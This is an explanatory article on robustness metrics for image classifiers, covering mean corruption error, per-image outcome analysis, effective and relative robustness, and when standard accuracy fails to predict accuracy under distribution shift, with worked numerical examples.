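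The retained share is also misleading when there are few classes, because it includes accuracy that guessing alone would achieve. If a classifier that separates tumours from healthy tissue drops from 90% to 50% on a balanced test set, its retained share is 56%, although it now does no better than guessing. With 1,000 classes, guessing is right only about 0.1% of the time, so ImageNet results are hardly affected.

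**The mCE can hide a failure on one corruption because it is an average.** Suppose a classifier has a corruption error of 0.70 on 14 corruptions and gets every image with impulse noise wrong. AlexNet already gets 92% of those images wrong, so the classifier's corruption error on impulse noise is only 1.08, and its mCE is 0.726. A classifier with a corruption error of 0.73 on all 15 corruptions would rank below it. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, is a real example. Its mCE of 104.4% is close to AlexNet's 100%, and it is about as good as AlexNet on 14 corruptions. But its corruption error on JPEG compression is 134%, because it gets about 81% of the images wrong and AlexNet gets 61% wrong.

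Averages can also make a narrow improvement look general. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* studies training on random pixel changes, which resemble some of the test corruptions. It therefore reports a second average without the four noise corruptions, to show whether the benefit extends to blur, weather and the other corruptions.

The average over severities hides differences in the same way. One classifier might get 56% of images wrong at every severity, while another gets 20%, 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% wrong as severity increases. Their corruption errors would be identical, but the second would make far fewer mistakes in light fog. Dünkel and colleagues found that rankings can change with severity, so the five separate results are worth publishing even when a paper uses the mean as its main score.

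The mean corruption error (mCE) divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, so a point of error counts for more on corruptions that AlexNet handled well. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise and 56.5% wrong under changes in brightness, so a point of error on brightness affects the mCE about 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise. The imbalance is greater in the relative mCE, which divides by the increase in AlexNet's error from clean to corrupted images. That increase is about 13 points for brightness and 49 for impulse noise, so a point on brightness counts about 3.8 times as much.

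These weights come from how one network from 2012 performed, and there is no reason they should match what matters to a user today. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error next to the mCE, so readers can check whether the weighting changes the ranking.

A different baseline can make the relative score very unstable. If the baseline loses only one point on some corruption and the tested classifier loses three, the relative corruption error is 3, although neither classifier lost much accuracy. If the baseline gains accuracy while the tested classifier loses it, the score is negative.

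Some papers have also changed the formula but kept the name. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) defines the mCE with a baseline model of the researchers' choice instead of AlexNet. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) keeps the names "mCE" and "relative mCE" but doesn't divide by a baseline. ResNet-50 would score 77 on the original mCE and about 61 on this version, so a reader who assumed the formulas were the same would mistake the difference for a large improvement.

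Even with the original formula, an mCE below 1 means only that a model makes fewer errors than the baseline on corrupted images, in the weighted average. *DFM-X* (2023) takes it to mean that the model is more robust, but the model may simply make fewer errors on all images, as ResNet-50 does compared with AlexNet.

### What happened to each image

All of these scores are calculated from totals. When the altered images are copies of the standard ones, as in ImageNet-C or the rephotographed sets, researchers can also compare a classifier's answers on the two versions of each image. Wei and colleagues sort the results into five outcomes. The last two columns show two ways in which classifier A could have gone from 76 right answers to 40 on the same 100 images.

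| Outcome | Clean image | Altered copy | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip | Right | Wrong | 36 | 60 |
| Correction | Wrong | Right | 0 | 24 |
| Persistent error | Wrong | Same wrong answer | 14 | 0 |
| Changed error | Wrong | Different wrong answer | 10 | 0 |
| Retained correctness | Right | Right | 40 | 16 |

The accuracy gap is the number of harmful flips minus the number of corrections, which is 36 in both cases. In case 1, the alteration produces no corrections, and the classifier still recognises 40 of the 76 objects it recognised before. In case 2, it still recognises only 16 of those 76 (21%), and its other 24 right answers are on images it used to get wrong. The retained share is 53% in both cases, so despite its name it doesn't measure how many of the original right answers survived.

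More generally, the percentage of images that a classifier gets right both times is at least S + T − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of S and T. For classifier A, the range is 16% to 40%.

The range is also wide in practice. Wei and colleagues ran 44 classifiers on ImageNet photographs with nine types of synthetic corruption at two severities. On average, the predictions for 13.9% of the images went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Overall accuracies alone would have narrowed that figure only to a range of about 47 percentage points, and accuracies for each class to a range of about 28. Publishing the prediction for each image removes the uncertainty and requires no new runs of the model.

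Using the same images twice also makes the measured gap more precise, because an image that is hard to classify when clean tends to be hard when altered. Under the synthetic corruptions, the standard error of the gap was about 40% smaller than it would have been with unrelated images in the two sets. The reduction was under 10% in the most extreme rephotographing conditions, where the classifiers misclassified nearly every image.

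Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier used paired images to measure stability. Their ImageNet-P consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The *flip probability* is the share of steps at which the classifier's answer changes, whether or not either answer is right. ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps when the photograph gradually changed in scale. A more stable classifier is not necessarily more accurate. One that always answers "goldfish" has a flip probability of zero, and networks of the older VGG design were sometimes as stable as ResNets or more so, though they did worse on corrupted images.

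**Confidence can drop while accuracy stays the same.** Many systems act on a prediction only if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise pass the image to a person. Wei and colleagues give the example of MAE ViT-L, a large classifier, on photographs of prints taken under one set of conditions. They set the threshold to accept about 80% of clean images. For 23.2% of the photographs, the prediction was still correct but its confidence had fallen below the threshold. Only 0.6% had gone from an accepted right answer to an accepted wrong one. The first group doesn't affect accuracy, but someone would now have to check those images by hand.

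Counts of the five outcomes can't always settle such questions. Suppose a system accepts answers with at least 80% confidence and passes the rest to a person. It classifies two clean photographs of the same class correctly, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%. After alteration, one copy is classified correctly with 60% confidence and the other wrongly with 80%. If the wrong copy comes from the first photograph, an accepted right answer has become an accepted error. If it comes from the second, the accepted error is on a photograph the system would have passed to a person when clean, and the right answer for the first photograph has dropped below the threshold. The outcome counts are the same in both cases (one retained correctness and one harmful flip), so only the record for each image can distinguish them.

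### Using cheap tests to choose images for expensive ones

Records for individual images can also help researchers choose which ones to retest with a real camera. In the experiment described earlier, Wei and colleagues ranked images by the average probability of the correct class under 18 synthetic corruptions. The riskiest 20% contained 67% of the harmful flips under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by confidence on the clean images instead captured 58% and 36%. A random 20% of the images would contain about 20% of the flips.

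Clean confidence probably does worse because it is a single number that leaves out most of what the network has computed about the image. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) analyses this limitation in detail.

The results are better than they look, because in many of the conditions more than a fifth of the images fail. Even a perfect ranking would have found only 88% of the failures on screens and 64% on prints, on average. The 45% on prints is less disappointing when compared with that maximum, but random choice also looks better by the same comparison.

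The researchers also tried ranking images by how much probability they lost under corruption, rather than by how much was left. This found 57% of the failures on screens, about the same as ranking by clean confidence, and 45% on prints, the same as the main method. As with classifiers A and B, a smaller loss doesn't guarantee a better result. An image that drops from 45% to 30% loses less than one that drops from 99% to 70%, but it is closer to being misclassified.

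To check whether the ranking merely picked out difficult classes, they gave each image the score of another image from the same class. They measured the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen failure ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, which is 0.5 for a useless ranking. With the swapped scores, this probability fell from 0.85 to 0.55 on screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 on prints, so most of the useful information was about the individual image rather than its class.

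Mild changes such as mirroring, small shifts and slight rotations were less informative than corruptions. A ranking based on 18 mild changes found 60% and 37% of the failures. The corruptions were also stronger, so this doesn't prove that noise and blur are a better type of test. The classifiers got 2% of the mildly changed images wrong, compared with 6% of the corrupted images at the lower severity and 14% at the higher one.

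The method stops working when the conditions are bad enough. In the most extreme print conditions, 96% of the previously correct images failed, and the ranking was barely better than chance at 0.51. The evidence also comes from a single pool of 1,000 original photographs, and nobody has yet checked whether people can still recognise the objects in the rephotographed versions. If some objects are unrecognisable, some of the failures that the ranking found are on images that no classifier could be expected to get right.

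## Effective robustness: accuracy beyond what the standard test predicts

Shifted accuracy rewards any classifier that is good at recognising objects in general, while the accuracy gap favours weak classifiers, which have less to lose. Taori and colleagues wanted a score that avoids both problems. Their argument has three steps:

1. Among ordinary classifiers, meaning those that nobody designed to be robust, standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost exactly.
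2. Whatever raises a classifier's standard accuracy should therefore raise its shifted accuracy too, by an amount that researchers can calculate beforehand.
3. So a method deserves credit for robustness only if it raises shifted accuracy by more than that amount.

They call the excess *effective robustness*. The first step is a factual claim, which researchers have to check for each shift. The second assumes that a new classifier will behave like the old ones unless it differs from them in some important way. The third is a choice about what "robustness" should mean, and people who only want as many right answers as possible may not accept it.

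### How closely standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Taori and colleagues checked the first step on 78 ordinary ImageNet models, from AlexNet to the far more accurate EfficientNets. They plotted each model's standard accuracy against its accuracy on the newly gathered photographs of ImageNet-V2. Every model did worse on the new set, but the points lay almost exactly on a line, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. (r² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.) The r² was 0.95 on ObjectNet and on the main frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust.

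*Accuracy on the Line* reports an R² of 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, over 219 models. The researchers also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, a later set of pictures for the same classes. They varied network size and training settings in one experiment, tested each network after every pass through the training data in another, and trained on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of the images in a third. These changes altered accuracy on both datasets, but the models stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment.

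The researchers found the same on four other shifts, including artificial fog and satellite photographs from later years. Taori and colleagues had already tested ImageNet-V2, which was not one of the four. When they cut ImageNet's training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell just as the line predicts.

This matters because papers often change several things at once. If a new model is larger or trained for longer than the model it is compared with, the line already predicts some gain in shifted accuracy.

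Even when r² is near 1, individual models can fall about a point above or below the line, because the models range so widely in accuracy that such small deviations barely lower r². In Taori and colleagues' results for ImageNet-V2, one ordinary model (a wide version of ResNet-101) is 0.9 points below the line and another (GoogLeNet) is 1.0 points above it. The plain ResNet-50, which many papers use for comparison, is 0.8 points below. An effective robustness of half a point on this test set therefore doesn't show that a model is unusual.

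**Why there is a line at all** is only partly understood. *Accuracy on the Line* works out a simplified case. Suppose each image is a list of d numbers, and there are two equally common classes, centred on μ and −μ, with random scatter of size σ around each centre. A classifier multiplies the numbers by fixed weights θ and answers according to the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

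m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Now suppose a shift multiplies μ by c, multiplies the scatter by g, and adds to μ a step of length p in a random direction Δ. The same classifier then has accuracy Φ(m′), where

m′ = (c/g) · m + (p/(gσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

When d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero. Then m′ ≈ (c/g) · m for every such classifier, whatever its weights. The classifiers therefore fall on a straight line when m′ is plotted against m, on axes called the probit scale. The argument depends on Δ being independent of θ, so a classifier whose training data contained information about the shift could lie above the line.

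*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) explains the linear trend between standard and shifted accuracy by the similarity between models, which tend to get the same images right and wrong. A model that makes different mistakes from its predecessors can fall off the line. The paper shows that similarity is enough to produce a line under certain conditions, but not that it is the only possible cause. Some shifts produce no line, so effective robustness means little for them.

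### From two accuracies to one score

Calculating effective robustness takes five steps:

1. Choose the baseline models. Taori and colleagues used models trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet training set and without any robustness intervention.
2. Measure each model's standard accuracy S and shifted accuracy T on the same classes.
3. Convert both to the logit scale, where an accuracy x becomes ln(x/(1 − x)).
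4. Fit a straight line, logit(T) = a · logit(S) + b. This is the baseline trend.
5. For the model under study, find the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from its standard accuracy, convert the prediction back to a percentage, and subtract it from the model's actual shifted accuracy.

In symbols, if β(S) is the predicted shifted accuracy, then

β(S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · logit(S) + b)))

effective robustness = T − β(S)

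The logit scale stretches the range near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.20 on this scale, and going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is a step of 0.75. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the straightest lines. *Accuracy on the Line* and *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) use the similar probit scale. The 2024 paper also confirms that the baseline models form a strong linear trend before it calculates effective robustness.

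Taori and colleagues illustrate the idea with two models. One drops from 80% to 75% accuracy under a shift, and the other from 90% to 76%. The paper gives no line for this example, so the table uses an invented one with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| On the logit scale | ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 | ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 |
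| After subtracting 0.6 | 0.79 | 1.60 |
| Predicted shifted accuracy | 68.7% | 83.2% |
| Actual shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness | +6.3 points | −7.2 points |

The second model gets slightly more of the shifted images right, but an ordinary model with its standard accuracy would get many more.

In this example, the accuracy gap (5 points against 14) ranks the models in the same order as effective robustness, but the two rankings can differ. Effective robustness is the gap predicted by the line minus the actual gap, and on this line the predicted gap shrinks from 11.3 points at 80% accuracy on the standard test to 6.8 points at 90%. A model that drops from 90% to 82% has a smaller gap than one that drops from 80% to 70%, but lower effective robustness (−1.2 points against +1.3). For the same reason, a smaller gap in a larger model isn't by itself evidence of robustness.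 Dünkel and colleagues generated test images and found that larger networks lost less accuracy on them on average, which could happen even if all the networks were on the baseline trend.

### Relative robustness

A useless change can also produce high effective robustness. Suppose a model lies exactly on the invented line, with 90% standard and 83.2% shifted accuracy. If it is changed to ignore the picture half the time and name one of the 1,000 classes at random, its accuracies fall to about 45% and 41.6%. The line predicts only 31.0% shifted accuracy for a standard accuracy of 45%, so the altered model has an effective robustness of +10.6 points. *Accuracy on the Line* describes this trick, which works because the baseline trend is straight on the logit or probit scale but curved in ordinary percentages.

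Taori and colleagues therefore report a second number, *relative robustness*, which is the shifted accuracy of a model with an intervention minus that of the same model without it. For the sabotaged model it is −41.5 points. They consider an intervention useful only if both numbers are positive. A simple equation connects them:

change in effective robustness = relative robustness − change in predicted shifted accuracy

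Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images with small pixel changes chosen to make it fail, shows why both are necessary. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust with the stricter scoring, which also counts the neighbouring frames. Their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, one of the largest effects in the study.

The researchers also compared the models based on ResNet-50 directly with the ordinary ResNet-50. The group's effective robustness averaged +4.3 points, but its relative robustness averaged −8.5. If the ordinary ResNet-50 is close to the line, the group's lower standard accuracy predicts a fall of about 13 points in accuracy on the videos. The smaller fall of 8.5 therefore counts as effective robustness, even though these models misclassify more of the videos, on average, than the ordinary network does.

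Which intervention is best can also depend on which of the two numbers is used, even when both are positive. The next table shows ResNet-50s trained on altered images and tested on the main frames of YTBB-Robust. A ResNet-50 trained on unaltered images has an accuracy of 76.1% on the full standard test.

| Alteration used in training | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
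|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 63.3% | +6.9 | +1.8 |
| Pixelation | 68.5% | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| JPEG compression | 73.6% | +5.4 | +6.3 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7% | +4.8 | +5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0% | +3.6 | +4.0 |

Greyscale training ranks first on effective robustness but last on relative robustness, because it reduces standard accuracy by 13 points and so lowers the accuracy predicted under shift. JPEG training gives the highest accuracy on the video frames. However, none of these methods consistently helped on other natural shifts, and on ImageNet-V2 the JPEG model is 0.2 points below its predicted accuracy.

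### What the testbed showed in 2020

The full testbed has 204 models and 213 test conditions, and running it produced about a billion predictions. Taori and colleagues list the 78 ordinary models, 86 with a robustness intervention, and 30 trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set. These counts add up to 194, not 204. The conditions include natural shifts, corruptions, images redrawn in artistic styles, and attacks.

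Their main finding was that the interventions available at the time did little or nothing to raise accuracy on natural shifts above what the baseline trend predicts. The main exception was extra training data, which helped only some models and never by much on ImageNet-V2. The table shows some of the models that are at least as accurate as a ResNet-50 on the standard test.

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
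|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images collected by Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.2 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | About 14 million ImageNet images | −1.4 |

The amount of data doesn't determine effective robustness, since two models that used the same 300 million images scored +1.1 and −0.2 points. Even +1.1 points closes little of the accuracy gap. At the EfficientNet's standard accuracy of 88.3%, the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2, and the model's actual drop is 7.5.

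The ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes has the highest effective robustness in the table, but it gets slightly fewer of the ImageNet-V2 photographs right than an ordinary ResNet-152. It scores 76.2% on the standard test, while the ordinary network scores 78.3% and is only 0.3 points above the line. The line rises by more than two points between these two accuracies, which is more than the difference in effective robustness.

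Taori and colleagues looked for the cause by varying the training data. Cutting the number of images per class did not change effective robustness, and neither did cutting the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 or 125. This suggests that more data of the same kind is not enough to improve it. But they could only make ImageNet smaller, and they point out that the benefit might appear only in much larger datasets.

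These results cover models available in 2020. Later models trained on images and captions from the web, such as CLIP, lie much further above the line, which raises the separate problem of comparing models with different training data.

### Whether gains on synthetic shifts carry over

Synthetic shifts are easy to make, so it would help if a model that does well on them also did well on natural ones. Taori and colleagues tested whether this is so, using the models with interventions or extra data. For each natural shift, they calculated the correlation between a model's effective robustness on it and its robustness to corruptions or to attacks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

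| Natural shift | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, main frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, main frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. But nearly all the models are within two points of the line on that test set, and some of this variation is chance, so no measure could predict it very well. The correlation is good evidence that corruption robustness hadn't produced large gains on ImageNet-V2, but weaker evidence that it is unrelated to effective robustness in general.

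Effective robustness to some individual corruptions correlated more strongly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 than the average did. For artificial brightening, the correlation was 0.56. However, the ResNet-50 trained on brightened images was 0.3 points below the ImageNet-V2 line, so the correlation doesn't make brightening a useful training method.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in the same year that synthetic methods can help on natural shifts. They introduced DeepAugment, which randomly damages the internal workings of a network built to compress or sharpen images, then passes each training picture through it. The resulting picture is distorted but still shows the same object. They combined DeepAugment with AugMix, which layers random simple edits on each picture.

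On ImageNet-R, the artistic renditions, the combination cut a ResNet-50's error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%. Its error rate on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%, so better standard accuracy cannot explain the gain. Taori and colleagues added these models to their testbed and confirmed the result. Effective robustness on ImageNet-R was +10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and +11.2 for a larger ResNeXt-101. Among interventions other than adversarial training, corruption robustness had a correlation of 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R, compared with 0.35 for the whole group.

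The second piece of evidence came from the group's blurry Flickr photographs. Every intervention that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error rate.

These results rule out the claim that synthetic training never helps on natural shifts, which Hendrycks and colleagues attributed to an earlier version of Taori and colleagues' paper. In the published version, Taori and colleagues say only that there is often little or no transfer. The same DeepAugment models also support this weaker claim, since they have no effective robustness on ObjectNet, and the ResNet-50 model scores −0.1 points on ImageNet-V2.

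Hendrycks and colleagues also found shifts on which their method, DeepAugment, failed. On French shop fronts, it raised the error rate from 56.7% to 59.1%. On DeepFashion Remixed, a set of clothing pictures with changes in size, viewpoint and zoom, pretraining on more ImageNet data gave the best result and raised both the standard and shifted scores by 3.2 points. They concluded that only standard performance seemed to matter there. Taori and colleagues explain most reported gains the same way.

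The two groups mostly agree about the measurements but differ over which natural shifts to generalise from. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that distorting the training pictures makes a network rely less on texture, which would explain why distortion helps with embroidery and blur but not with foreign architecture. If they are right, a gain on ImageNet-C is a reason to expect gains on natural shifts that alter texture or fine detail, but it provides little evidence about other kinds.

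### Why not just use shifted accuracy?

Someone choosing a classifier for blurry photographs should pick the one that gets the most of them right, even if another model exceeds its predicted accuracy by more. Of Taori and colleagues' two models, this person should take the second, which is more accurate on both the shifted images (76% against 75%) and the standard ones, even though the first has higher effective robustness.

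*Accuracy on the Line* accepts both high shifted accuracy and a small gap as legitimate goals, and accepts raising standard accuracy as a valid way to reach the first. But a method that works this way should be compared with other ways of raising standard accuracy, such as a better architecture or training schedule. If a robustness method adds two points of shifted accuracy and a larger network adds four, the method isn't much of an advance. Effective robustness is mainly useful for comparing methods in this way.

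Effective robustness could matter to users indirectly if a method's extra accuracy persisted when developers applied it to better networks. DeepAugment with AugMix is encouraging because its effective robustness on ImageNet-R was about the same for the ResNeXt-101 as for the weaker ResNet-50.

There is also evidence against such hopes. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took networks already trained on a large dataset and trained them further on ImageNet, a process called fine-tuning. They measured effective robustness after every pass through the data. It rose at first and then declined, and on ImageNet-V2 it had vanished by the end. Networks trained from scratch had little effective robustness at any stage.

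Accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests kept rising while effective robustness fell, so the finished network is the better choice for use, even though it has no effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to maintain effective robustness at high accuracy, but none worked. They still think networks halfway through training are worth studying because they make unusual predictions. At peak effective robustness, these networks correctly classified 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong.

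### Which models count as ordinary

The baseline trend depends on the models used to fit it. If fitting to a different set of models moved the invented line's intercept from −0.6 to −0.5, the prediction for a standard accuracy of 80% would rise from 68.7% to 70.8%, and the first model's effective robustness would fall from +6.3 to +4.2 points, even though the model itself had not changed.

Separating ordinary models from robustness interventions takes some judgement. Taori and colleagues count models trained with AutoAugment and RandAugment, which apply automatically chosen edits to the training images, as ordinary. They count models trained with CutMix and Mixup, which splice or blend images, as robustness interventions. Yet all four methods alter training images, and developers use them all to raise standard accuracy.

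On ImageNet-V2 the choice makes little difference because nearly every model is close to the same line. It matters more where the points scatter, as on YTBB-Robust, or where interventions have large effects, as on ImageNet-R. Comparing two models with the same standard accuracy doesn't depend on the line at all, because it predicts the same shifted accuracy for both. The difference in their effective robustness is then the difference in their shifted accuracies. The further apart their standard accuracies are, the more the comparison depends on the line's shape.

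The line is also less reliable beyond the range of the baseline models. The most accurate ordinary model in Taori and colleagues' list scores 84.7% on the standard test. The EfficientNet-L2 scores 88.3%, so its effective robustness of +1.1 points depends on the assumption that the line holds for another 3.6 points.

Models trained on different datasets can follow different lines. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits one line to 36 models trained on ImageNet and another to models trained on YFCC, a large collection of Flickr images. A model's effective robustness then depends on which line researchers use as the baseline. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* fits the line only to models trained from scratch on the dataset that supplies the standard test. The score then measures how far a pretrained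 model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what the line predicts for a model trained on that dataset alone.

Even a carefully chosen baseline reflects the models that were common when it was fitted. If every developer adopted a method that raised accuracy under distribution shift by five points, later baselines would include models that used it. The method's effective robustness would then fall to about zero, even though its benefit stayed the same. An effective robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also lists its baseline models and gives the slope and intercept of the fitted line.

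## When standard accuracy does not predict shifted accuracy

Effective robustness is a model's distance from the baseline trend between standard and shifted accuracy, so it means little unless ordinary models follow a trend. They do on ImageNet-V2 and several other shifts. On some shifts, however, researchers have found that the two accuracies are only weakly related, that their relationship is curved, or that shifted accuracy falls as standard accuracy rises.

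### Scatter at a new hospital

The clearest case of scatter is Camelyon17-WILDS, a task of finding tumours in small patches of tissue from a new hospital, which stains and scans its samples differently. *Accuracy on the Line* includes many networks with a standard accuracy of about 95% on this task. Their accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to about 95%.

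If someone fitted a line anyway, and it predicted 75% accuracy at the new hospital for a standard accuracy of 95%, the effective robustness of ordinary models would range from −25 to +20 points. A new method that scored +10 would not be unusual.

Random variation between training runs doesn't fully explain the scatter, because it remained when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten runs. Starting from networks already trained on ImageNet didn't reduce the scatter. Strongly altering the training images reduced it considerably but didn't eliminate it.

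The test set may cause some of the scatter. Patches from the same slide look alike, so the set contains fewer independent examples than patches. To test this, the researchers built versions of CIFAR-10 in which many images were altered copies of a few originals. Repetitive test images increased the scatter much more than repetitive training images did.

### Gaussian noise and the shape of the data

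On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy also predicts accuracy under Gaussian noise poorly, although Gaussian noise is one of the simplest corruptions to describe mathematically. The linear fit between the two accuracies has an R² of 0.44 for Gaussian noise, compared with 0.99 for artificial fog.

The simplified theory behind the line, with class centres μ and −μ and a classifier that weights the numbers in an image by θ, suggests why. The version described earlier assumed that images scatter equally in every direction around their class centre. Now let the scatter have a covariance Σ, a table that records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(m), where

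m = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)

and θᵀΣθ is the variance of the weighted sum. Adding independent noise with standard deviation s to every number changes this to

m′ = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²)

so that

m′/m = 1 / √(1 + s²‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ)

All classifiers can fall on one line only if this ratio is the same for all of them. It is the same if the scatter is equal in every direction, but otherwise it depends on each classifier's weights.

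For example, suppose one classifier relies on a strong feature that averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Another relies on a faint feature that averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have m = 2 and are right 97.7% of the time. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature reduces m to 2/√2 = 1.41 for the first classifier, which is then right 92.1% of the time. For the second, m falls to 0.2/√1.01 = 0.20 and accuracy falls to 57.9%.

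In photographs, the strong features of this kind are broad areas of light and dark, which vary a lot from picture to picture, and the faint ones are fine details, which vary much less. Noise that is independent at every pixel obscures the fine detail first. Two networks with the same standard accuracy could therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy under such noise if one relies more on fine detail.

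The theory also predicts that the line returns if the noise has the same covariance as the data, up to a constant factor. Such noise is strong where the data vary a lot and weak where they vary little. In the example, the noise on the faint feature would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and both classifiers' accuracy would drop to 92.1%. When the researchers gave the noise the covariance of the CIFAR-10 images, keeping its overall strength similar, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

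This is good evidence that covariance matters, because the prediction came from the theory and was tested on real networks. But the theory covers only linear classifiers on Gaussian data, and it doesn't explain all the experimental results. The researchers say that an ideal theory would explain precisely why fog preserves the linear trend and plain noise doesn't. They also found that the trend is straighter on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption, but did not explain why.

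Accuracy under adversarial attack departs from the linear trend for a different reason. An attacker chooses the change to each image that most harms a particular classifier's predictions, so the shift depends on that classifier's weights. Two models with the same standard accuracy can therefore have very different accuracy under attack, depending on their training.

### The bend in ImageNet-A

Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises with standard accuracy, but the slope changes around ResNet-50's accuracy because ResNet-50 was used to filter the images in the set. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. For models well above ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet is associated with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The researchers therefore fitted the trend separately below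 and above ResNet-50's accuracy.

A single line fitted to all the models would give misleading scores across the whole range of accuracy. The weakest and strongest models would tend to lie above the line and those near ResNet-50 below it, regardless of their robustness. A line fitted only to the weaker models would be worse, because it would predict near-zero accuracy on ImageNet-A for every model. If an ordinary network in the steep range improved by two points on ImageNet, it would gain at least 16 points on ImageNet-A, and nearly all of that gain would count as effective robustness.

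When the slope is this steep, even a correct fit turns small errors in standard accuracy into large errors in predicted ImageNet-A accuracy. The matching standard test has about 10,000 images, so a standard accuracy of 92% has a sampling error of nearly 0.3 points. The predicted ImageNet-A accuracy changes by 8 points for each point of standard accuracy, so that error moves it by more than 2 points.

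The steep slope also means that newer models quickly closed much of the gap. Taori and colleagues compare this with Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning about text whose makers also filtered it against existing models. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. A set filtered this way may be hard mainly for the kind of model used as the filter.

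### How a spurious cue reverses the trend

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, like the snow around the snowplows. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of cows, which usually stand on grass in photographs, and camels, which usually stand on sand.

To see how this affects the trend, suppose that classifying by the animal's shape is correct for 85% of photographs in any test set. Classifying by background is correct for 95% of the standard photographs. It is correct for only 20% in a shifted set where most of the animals have swapped backgrounds, and for 88% in a second, milder shifted set. Each classifier in the table uses the background for a random share of the photographs and shape for the rest.

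| Share judged by background | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with swapped backgrounds | Accuracy with less reliable backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 90% | 52.5% | 86.5% |
| All | 95% | 20% | 88% |

When the backgrounds are swapped, shifted accuracy falls 6.5 points for every point gained in standard accuracy. When the backgrounds are only made less reliable, shifted accuracy still rises with standard accuracy, because the background still predicts the label better than shape does. A spurious cue therefore reverses the trend only if the shift makes it less predictive than the cues the classifier would otherwise use.

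Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that higher standard accuracy can accompany lower shifted accuracy in practice. They took ten networks already trained on the Camelyon17 task and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers that shared a starting network, those with slightly higher standard accuracy usually did worse at the new hospital.

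The differences in standard accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained groups of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of standard accuracy and made the falling trend obvious. Some plots also showed a rising trend, which suggests that accuracy at the new hospital first rises with standard accuracy, then falls as the classifier adapts too closely to the training hospitals.

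They found reversals of varying strength on four of five further datasets, using standard training methods without the penalty. One was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In each training run, the pass with the highest standard accuracy tended not to have the highest shifted accuracy.

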